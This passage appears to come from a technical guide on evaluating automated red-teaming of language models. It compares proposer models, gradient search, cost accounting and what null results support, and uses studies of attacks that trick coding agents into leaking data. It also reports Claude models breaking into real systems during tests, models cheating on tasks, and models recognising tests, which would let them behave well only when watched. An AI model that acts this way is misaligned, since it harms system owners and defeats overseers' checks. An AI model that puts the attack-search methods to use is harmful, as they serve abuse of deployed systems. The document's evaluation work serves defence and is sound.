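Other inputs are missing because the proposer can't write them. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with the untrained GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved tricking a coding agent into leaking data. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. Some of the more complex kinds of attack appeared only late in GPT-Red's training. A search with a weaker proposer would have missed these, and better instructions might not have helped.

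### What gradient search can and can't add

Gradient search has no preference for natural text, so it might seem to remove the bias. Whether it does depends on where it starts.

When gradient search starts from a proposal, it mostly explores nearby inputs. If it changes only tokens appended to the proposal, the topic, language and layout stay as the proposer wrote them. Even if it can change every token, it would have to replace nearly all of them to turn an English request into a Welsh one. Most of the inputs in between would be meaningless mixtures that score no better, so the search is unlikely to reach the Welsh request.

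Gradient search can start from random text instead of a proposal, and can then reach strings that no proposer would write. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers also often miss unnatural inputs that gradient methods find. But a random start is no more likely to lead to Welsh inputs, and usually leads to the unreadable strings described earlier. Gradient search also has its own bias. A search that scores the probability of "Here is a limerick" will tend to miss inputs that make the model begin its limerick another way.

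A tester concerned with ordinary use might see the proposer's preference for natural text as an advantage. A failure on a question that a real user might ask can harm someone who meant no harm. Unreadable strings matter only if someone sets out to attack the model, so this tester doesn't need the proposer to write them.

The reply is reasonable, but natural text isn't always realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied audits in which a language model plays the user, and measured how hard it is to tell the transcripts from real use. The audits had an average "realism win rate" of 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%. So the auditor's text was fluent but still easy to distinguish from what real users and systems produce.

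A proposer whose requests all read like tests would miss any failure that occurs only when the target model takes a request to be real. In the audits by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. More realistic requests don't always reveal more failures, however. In the study by Kissane and colleagues, more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often the target model cheated on its tasks.

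### Using several models as proposers

The most direct remedy is to use different models. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Language models wrote the programs, and the search kept them in a grid, as Rainbow Teaming does. The grid's two axes describe how a program behaves, including how much of the memory it touches.

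The mixed search ran GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 side by side. In each round, every model made 62 calls, mostly to rewrite programs from its own grid. It then sent its best program to the other three, which used it as an opponent and added it to their grids if its cell there was empty. The researchers merged the four grids at the end. For comparison, they ran four copies of one model in the same way, and one model alone with 250 calls per round.

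| Proposers | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% |
| Four different models | 80.6% |

Four copies did no better than one, so the gain came from the differences between the models rather than from running several searches. Exchanged programs were also more likely to fall into an empty cell when they came from a different model. For programs sent to GPT-5.2, the rate was 45% from a different model and 9% from a copy of GPT-5.2. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 48% and 35%.

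The paper also reports a higher total quality score for the mixed search, but a figure caption contradicts this, so the number of cells is the safer comparison. The single-model results appear to be averages over the four models, so the best single model may have come closer to the mixture than the average did. The mixed search also had more varied opponents, which could have improved its results independently of the proposals. Core War programs have little in common with plain-language attacks, where different models' proposals overlap more. No direct test on language models as targets shows how large the gain would be.

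A tester can start with two or three models from different developers and give each its own pool, so that the fastest to improve doesn't crowd out the others.

### Recombining text outside the usual range

A search can also build inputs that its proposer would almost never write in one go. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, explain why sampling alone rarely produces them. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that a model writes a text *y* of *T* steps, and *H* the average of −log *P*(*y*) over its texts. Under their assumptions, nearly all samples satisfy

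$$\big|-\log P(y)-H\big|\le\epsilon T,$$

and the chance of a sample outside this band shrinks exponentially as *T* grows. If the program cuts two samples and joins the pieces, the result can fall outside the band with a chance that doesn't vanish.

Suppose texts of 100 tokens average 2 units of −log *P* per token, for a total of 200, and the band runs from 150 to 250. Each half of a text contributes about 100. If the second half instead follows the first half of a different text, it is less predictable and might contribute 180, bringing the total to 280. Sampling would almost never produce such a text. Gradient search can find texts that are much less probable still. The strongest input in the "dog" task had a perplexity of 18,840, or 9.8 units per token.

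Being outside the band doesn't make a text useful, as the researchers stress. Their method therefore splits the goal into sub-goals and gives partial credit for each:

$$s(g)=\alpha V_g+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{s(g')},$$

where *V<sub>g</sub>* measures how well a candidate meets goal *g*, and the last term is its average score on the sub-goals. In the limerick test, the sub-goals might be a five-line reply and a rhyming one. If request A gets five lines without rhymes, its score with *α* = 0.5 is 0.25. Request B, which gets rhymes but too many lines, also scores 0.25. The method scores a pair by the better parent on each sub-goal, so A and B together score 0.5, and the program is more likely to combine them than two requests with the same strength.

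On logic puzzles, training on the results of this search improved a small model, while standard training barely did. Removing the recombination made the result worse. Removing the sub-goals made it about as bad as standard training, or worse, so unusual candidates were of little use without a score to pick out the good ones. The method is also slower than standard training. In another experiment, each training step took 309 seconds instead of 64, though accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 4.0% to 9.1%. A tree search that took 382 seconds per step reached only 4.3%.

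The argument about leaving the band covers only direct cutting and joining. In the experiments on mathematics, programming and open problems, a language model combined the pieces by rewriting them, which could bring the text back to the model's usual style. To find unusual inputs, a red-teaming program should therefore test the joined text before asking a proposer to smooth it. This is an inference from reasoning tasks, and the paper's experiments didn't include attacks.

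### A reserved share of uninformed proposals

The program can also make some of the choices itself, at random. The comparison in *Mutation Without Variation* showed that random changes don't share a language model's preference for familiar structures.

Random text would be a poor equivalent in red-teaming because it would almost never form a request. A better method is to randomise the features of the request and have the proposer write it. Suppose the program picks one of 20 languages, one of 10 layouts and one of 5 lengths, all with equal probability. Each of the 1,000 combinations then comes up once in 1,000 draws on average. One of them is a short request in Welsh inside a table, which the proposer might choose by itself once in 100,000 proposals. If a tenth of a 10,000-proposal budget goes to randomised requests and the rest to ordinary proposals, the chance of producing that combination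 at least once is 66%, the same as for the second proposer in the first table, provided the proposer follows the instructions.

No study appears to have measured the best share of random combinations for red-teaming, and a tenth is only a reasonable starting point. The program should not reduce this share during the run, even though most random combinations fail. The lists of features also have gaps, so a person should extend them whenever they don't cover a failure that turns up.

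### Testing for gaps

A tester can check for some gaps without running the target model. The program draws 10,000 proposals and counts how many have a given feature, such as a language other than English. If none do, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, the usual 95% limit when a count is zero. This takes far less compute than a search, but it works only for features the tester thinks to count.

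**Swapping the proposer** tests for gaps that no one has listed. The tester runs two searches that differ only in the proposer, and a person sorts the confirmed failures into kinds. Suppose the first search finds 30 kinds and the second finds 20, with 15 in common. The first search then found 75% of the second's kinds. If the two searches found kinds independently, the first search's 30 would also be about 75% of all kinds, so there would be about 40 in total. Together the searches found 35, so about 5 remain. But different models tend to make similar proposals, which increases the overlap, so the real number of missing kinds is probably higher.

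Planted failures give a firmer answer because the tester knows what there is to find. Someone trains a copy of the target model to misbehave in ten known situations, and the search runs without information about them. The situations should differ in language, layout, topic and length, and a person should choose them, since a language model would tend to pick ones that a proposer would also think of. If the search finds 6 of 10, its true rate could be from about 26% to 88%, so comparing two proposers requires more than ten situations. Planted failures may also be easier or harder to trigger than natural ones. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, gradient search often failed to find the planted triggers because they were too hard.

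The tester can also keep a set of human-written attacks out of the proposer's instructions and check how many of their kinds the search finds independently. Comparing success rates doesn't show which kinds the search misses. GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human contestants on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, but Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

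OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and all the human attacks from the contest then failed against it, although the grader wrongly counted one reply as a success. GPT-Red's attacks may therefore have covered most of what the contestants found. But the contestants had written their attacks for older models, and GPT-5.6 could have resisted some of them without this training.

### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

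After a search, the log can be used to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{new}}=\frac{n_1}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of failures and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If a search finds 200 failures and 8 kinds appear once, the estimate is 4%. To see why this works, imagine removing each failure in turn and asking whether its kind still appears among the other 199. For 8 of the 200, it doesn't, so those failures would have been new.

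The estimate is rough because these counts are small. If another five kinds appear exactly twice, the estimate's standard error is about 2 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely a person sorts the failures, because sorting them into narrower kinds leaves more kinds that appear only once.

The estimate assumes that failures are independent draws from the same source, which isn't true of a search that builds on its successes. A search that has collapsed produces near-copies, so few kinds of failure appear only once, and the estimate can approach zero while many kinds remain undiscovered. A tester should therefore calculate the estimate from a separate batch of proposals written without feedback from earlier results.

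Even then, the estimate describes only what this proposer is likely to find next. Suppose two target models are identical except that one also fails on requests in Welsh. If the proposer never writes in Welsh, its logs for the two models will look the same, so no calculation from those logs can tell the models apart. A kind of failure that the proposer triggers very rarely also has almost no effect on the estimate. If 2% of proposals lead to failures, a kind triggered by one proposal in 100,000 makes up only 0.05% of failures, far too little to affect an estimate of 4%.

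We can measure what the first proposer leaves out by running a second one. Suppose the second search finds 100 failures, and 30 of them are of kinds the first never found. The chance of a new kind, estimated from the first proposer's log, was only 4%. If both searches used the same target model, judge and way of sorting failures, most of the difference between 4% and 30% comes from what the first proposer leaves out.

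## Checking that the combination beats its parts, and reporting the result

A finished search produces a list of failures and an attack success rate. Other runs are needed for comparison, to tell whether combining the proposer with gradient search produced that rate or whether one of them alone would have found as many failures for the same money.

### The runs to compare

A fair comparison needs at least five versions of the search (arms), all using the same behaviours, target model and judge.

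| Arm | In the limerick test | What the comparison with the combination shows |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | The proposer writes requests, and gradient search improves them | – |
| Proposer alone | The same proposer writes and rewrites requests, with scores as feedback | Whether gradient search adds anything |
| Gradient search from random starts | The search changes 20 random tokens after a plain request for a limerick | Whether the proposer adds anything |
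| Combination with an uninformed proposer | Random sentences of the same length replace the proposer's text | Whether the proposer's knowledge matters, or only the fresh starts |
| Repeated sampling | The proposer writes independent requests from one fixed prompt | Whether the search needs feedback at all |

The arm with the uninformed proposer is easy to overlook, but without it, the language model can get credit for freeing a stuck gradient search when random sentences would have done the same.

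Repeated sampling can be hard to beat. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, allowing each 120 attempts per behaviour. Averaged over 12 setups, independent attempts had a success rate of 55.9%, while PAIR and TAP, in which the proposer reads the results of its earlier attempts, averaged 14% and 15%. A new method with a 30% success rate would have looked twice as good as PAIR or TAP while doing much worse than independent sampling. However, the proposer was a small model, and a more capable one may make better use of feedback, as in the GPT-Red experiments.

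The combination should also beat running the two parts separately with half the budget each. Suppose that, with this split, the proposer finds failures on 30 of 100 behaviours and gradient search on 28, with 12 in common, so together they cover 46. A combination that covers 45 with the full budget may beat each part alone and still be no better than splitting the budget. If the logs record when each failure appeared, the tester can make this comparison without new runs.

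### Making the budgets equal

The arms use different resources. Repeated sampling needs proposer tokens, target replies and judge calls, while gradient search mostly needs forward passes. To compare them, the tester puts a price on each and adds up the cost per behaviour:

$$C=n_pc_p+n_gc_g+n_rc_r+n_jc_j+\frac{C_0}{m}.$$

The four products multiply the numbers of proposer calls, gradient steps, target replies and judge calls by their unit prices. *C*<sub>0</sub> is any one-off cost, such as training a proposer, and *m* is the number of behaviours that share it.

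On the tester's own hardware, a step costs its measured time multiplied by the machine's hourly price. Counting passes isn't enough, because some take much longer than others. The results of Ciosek and colleagues implied that one backward pass could take as long as hundreds of forward passes. A 200-token reply also needs about 200 passes in sequence, while the 512 candidates of a gradient step can run in parallel. The price of proposer calls should cover all input and output tokens, including any hidden reasoning and the tokens used in refusals and retries.

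Suppose a gradient step costs 0.5 cents, a target reply 0.1 cents, a judge call 0.3 cents and a proposer call 1 cent. The table gives invented results for 100 behaviours.

| | Combination | Gradient search, ignoring the proposer's cost | Gradient search, counting the proposer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 18,000 ($90.00) | 20,000 ($100.00) | 29,200 ($146.00) |
| Target replies | 4,500 ($4.50) | 2,000 ($2.00) | 3,000 ($3.00) |
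| Judge calls | 4,500 ($13.50) | 2,000 ($6.00) | 3,000 ($9.00) |
| Proposer calls | 5,000 ($50.00) | – | – |
| Total | $158, or $108 without the proposer | $108 | $158 |
| Behaviours with a failure | 45 | 36 | 47 |

If the tester ignores the proposer's cost, both methods have a budget of $108, and the combination beats gradient search by 45 behaviours to 36. Counting that cost gives gradient search another $50, which eliminates the combination's lead and puts gradient search ahead by 47 to 45, although a lead of two behaviours could easily be chance.

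The result depends on the prices. At 0.1 cents per proposer call, the calls would cost $5 instead of $50. Spending that $5 on gradient search instead would buy only about 5% more steps, and the combination would probably stay ahead. A report should therefore give the numbers of proposer calls and gradient steps as well as the total cost, so that readers can apply their own prices.

Cost per successful behaviour is a less reliable measure. It is $3.00 for the shorter gradient search and $3.36 for the longer one, although both use the same method. Searches tend to succeed on the easy behaviours first, so a small budget looks efficient.

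When the main limit is the number of queries a company allows to its model, rather than money, the tester should also compare the arms at an equal number of queries. Wei and colleagues did this on GPT-OSS-20B. Their search found 47 validated failures, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter, 18 for attack templates and 12 for human experts. This comparison doesn't measure the cost of finding each failure, since an expert may need several minutes to write one query.

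### What a budget of 120 samples includes

Red-TTT trains its proposer during the attack. In each round, the proposer writes eight attacks for one behaviour, the target model replies, and the program scores the replies and adjusts a small set of weights added to the proposer. After 15 rounds, or 120 attacks, the program resets these weights and moves on to the next behaviour. The results are a useful example of a fixed-budget comparison, but they are not evidence about the combination because Red-TTT does not use gradient search over tokens.

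Hu and colleagues compared training a proposer with having the same proposer make 120 independent attempts without training. They tested four target models and three ways of writing attacks on 200 HarmBench behaviours. Training raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, with gains of 9 to 23 percentage points across the 12 setups. Both arms began with the same proposer, so the difference comes from the training.

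The figure of 120 includes only the proposer's attacks, not the 15 training updates or some of the calls to the target model. To give partial credit, the program has the target model grade its own replies against a rubric, so the target model handles about 240 requests per behaviour instead of 120. Independent sampling doesn't require this grading.

Counting these calls probably wouldn't reverse the ranking. Hu and colleagues extended the control in only one setup, on Llama-3-8B, where it needed about 17 times as many attempts (roughly 2,000) to match Red-TTT. They don't claim that this multiple holds elsewhere.

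The choice of judge makes a bigger difference. The HarmBench classifier supplied the main part of the training reward and, together with a check for refusal phrases, also decided which attacks counted as successes. Hu and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judge the final replies from one of the three attack-writing methods. The table shows Red-TTT's lead over independent sampling in percentage points.

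| Target model | Original judge | Gemini, same instructions | Gemini, stricter rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 22.5 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

Red-TTT stays ahead in every case, but its average lead drops from 19 points to 9 and then to 7.5. The paper says stricter judging lowers the success rates but not the effect, which isn't true of the lead in percentage points. On gpt-oss-20b, Red-TTT's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5% with the same instructions. Gemini can be wrong too, but a reader who saw only the 72.4% would expect far more real failures than this.

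The paper also reports that Red-TTT succeeded on 23% to 69% of the behaviours on which all 120 independent attempts had failed. It does not compare this figure with a second batch of independent attempts, which would also succeed on some of those behaviours. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, all 120 fail 55% of the time, and at least one of another 120 then succeeds 45% of the time.

In both of the paper's case studies, the untrained proposer initially refused to write attacks. Some of the gain may therefore come from training away refusals. If so, a proposer that doesn't refuse would be a harder baseline to beat.

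### Repeated runs and fresh tests

Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but their program resets the proposer for every behaviour, so the 200 behaviours amount to 200 separate searches, which gives some protection against chance. On Llama-3-8B, the 17-point difference between 49% and 66% has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A search that shares a pool or a trained proposer across behaviours doesn't have this protection, because one unlucky early round can affect everything after it, so it needs several complete runs per arm. If runs of the same arm typically differ from their average by 6 points, the difference between two arms with five runs each has a standard error of 3.8 points. A gain of less than about 8 points would be inconclusive.

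Since the arms use the same behaviours, the tester can also compare them one behaviour at a time. Suppose that of 200 behaviours, the combination alone succeeds on 30, gradient search alone succeeds on 14, and both have the same result on the rest. The combination's success rate is then 8 percentage points higher, with a standard error of √(30 + 14)/200, or about 3.3 percentage points.

Reporting the best of many runs exaggerates a method's performance. If results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs averages 7.7 points above the mean. A researcher who reports the best of ten versions of a new method but runs the old method only once could therefore show a gain of nearly 8 points even if no version is better than the old method.

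Red-TTT's tests of its own components raise this concern. On Llama-3-8B, eight variants, each with one change, had success rates between 46% and 56%, averaging 49.5%, almost the same as the untrained proposer's 49%. The default version reached 66%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the components depend on each other. They may also have kept the default because it happened to do well. But the default settings also produced gains in the other 11 setups, which would be unlikely if the 66% were only luck.

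The usual protection is to choose the settings on one set of behaviours, fix them, and report results on another set. The two sets should cover different topics, so that near-copies of a behaviour don't end up in both. In the limerick test, someone who tuned the search on limericks could report results on sonnets and haiku. A judge that wasn't used in the search or the tuning should then decide which attacks succeeded.

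### What finding nothing supports

When a search finds no failures, the conclusion we can draw depends on how the program chose its inputs. Suppose a tester draws 300 requests at random from a log of real use, and the target model doesn't write a limerick in response to any of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* random draws without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

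This limit applies only to requests like those in the log, and it assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.25%. Even at 1%, a service with a million requests a day could produce 10,000 failures a day.

An adaptive search gives no such limit, even after 10,000 inputs. The program chooses each input based on earlier scores, so the inputs aren't independent of each other or a random sample of what users send.

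A null result from an adaptive search is still evidence if the search would probably have found a failure that existed. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that the target model has a certain kind of failure, and *s* the probability that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the failure exists is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

Let *q* be the probability, before searching, that the model has a failure of the kind being tested, and let *s* be the probability that the search finds such a failure if it exists. With *q* = 0.5, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a failure to 17% if *s* = 0.8, but only to 41% if *s* = 0.3. The tester can estimate *s* by planting known failures and measuring the fraction that the search finds.

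A search can also find nothing because it covered the wrong material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of past records for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident.

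The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This new search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. It is better evidence than the first scan because the known incidents tested whether the method worked. But finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

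### An outside review of a risk report

Tests that find no serious problem also count as evidence in assessments of a company's overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. One of its four supporting arguments rests on the company's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, a model could behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere, which would lower *s* in the formula above.

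In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

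The review therefore accepts the conclusion but gives much less weight to the tests. Someone judging a red-teaming search can make the same distinction. A target model may be safe to release because it can't do much damage, even if the search for failures was weak. But that argument will no longer hold when a more capable model replaces it, and the old null result won't show that the new model is safe.

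Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They said they had relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the published review has no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

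### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target model | Exact version, standing instructions and sampling settings |
| Access | Weights, output probabilities or replies only |
| Proposer | Model, full prompt, feedback it received, and refusals by behaviour |
| Gradient search | Starting texts, batch size, number of steps and stopping rule |
| Score and judges | What ranked the candidates, which judge counted successes, and whether that judge also guided the search |
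| Human check | Number of flagged replies that people read, and the share that were real failures |
| Arms | Results for all five on the same behaviours, with a reason for any missing arm |
| Budget | Proposer calls and tokens, forward and backward passes, target replies and judge calls for each arm, with prices and totals |
| One-off costs | Training, tuning and abandoned runs |
| Repeated runs | Number per arm, with the average and spread |
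| Behaviours | Which ones the tester used for tuning, and which were new |
| Failures | Number of different kinds, and the share that recurred when the tester ran the input again |
| Null results | How the program chose the inputs, with an upper limit on the rate for random draws or the share of planted failures found for an adaptive search |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the work, what they saw, and who could change or block publication |
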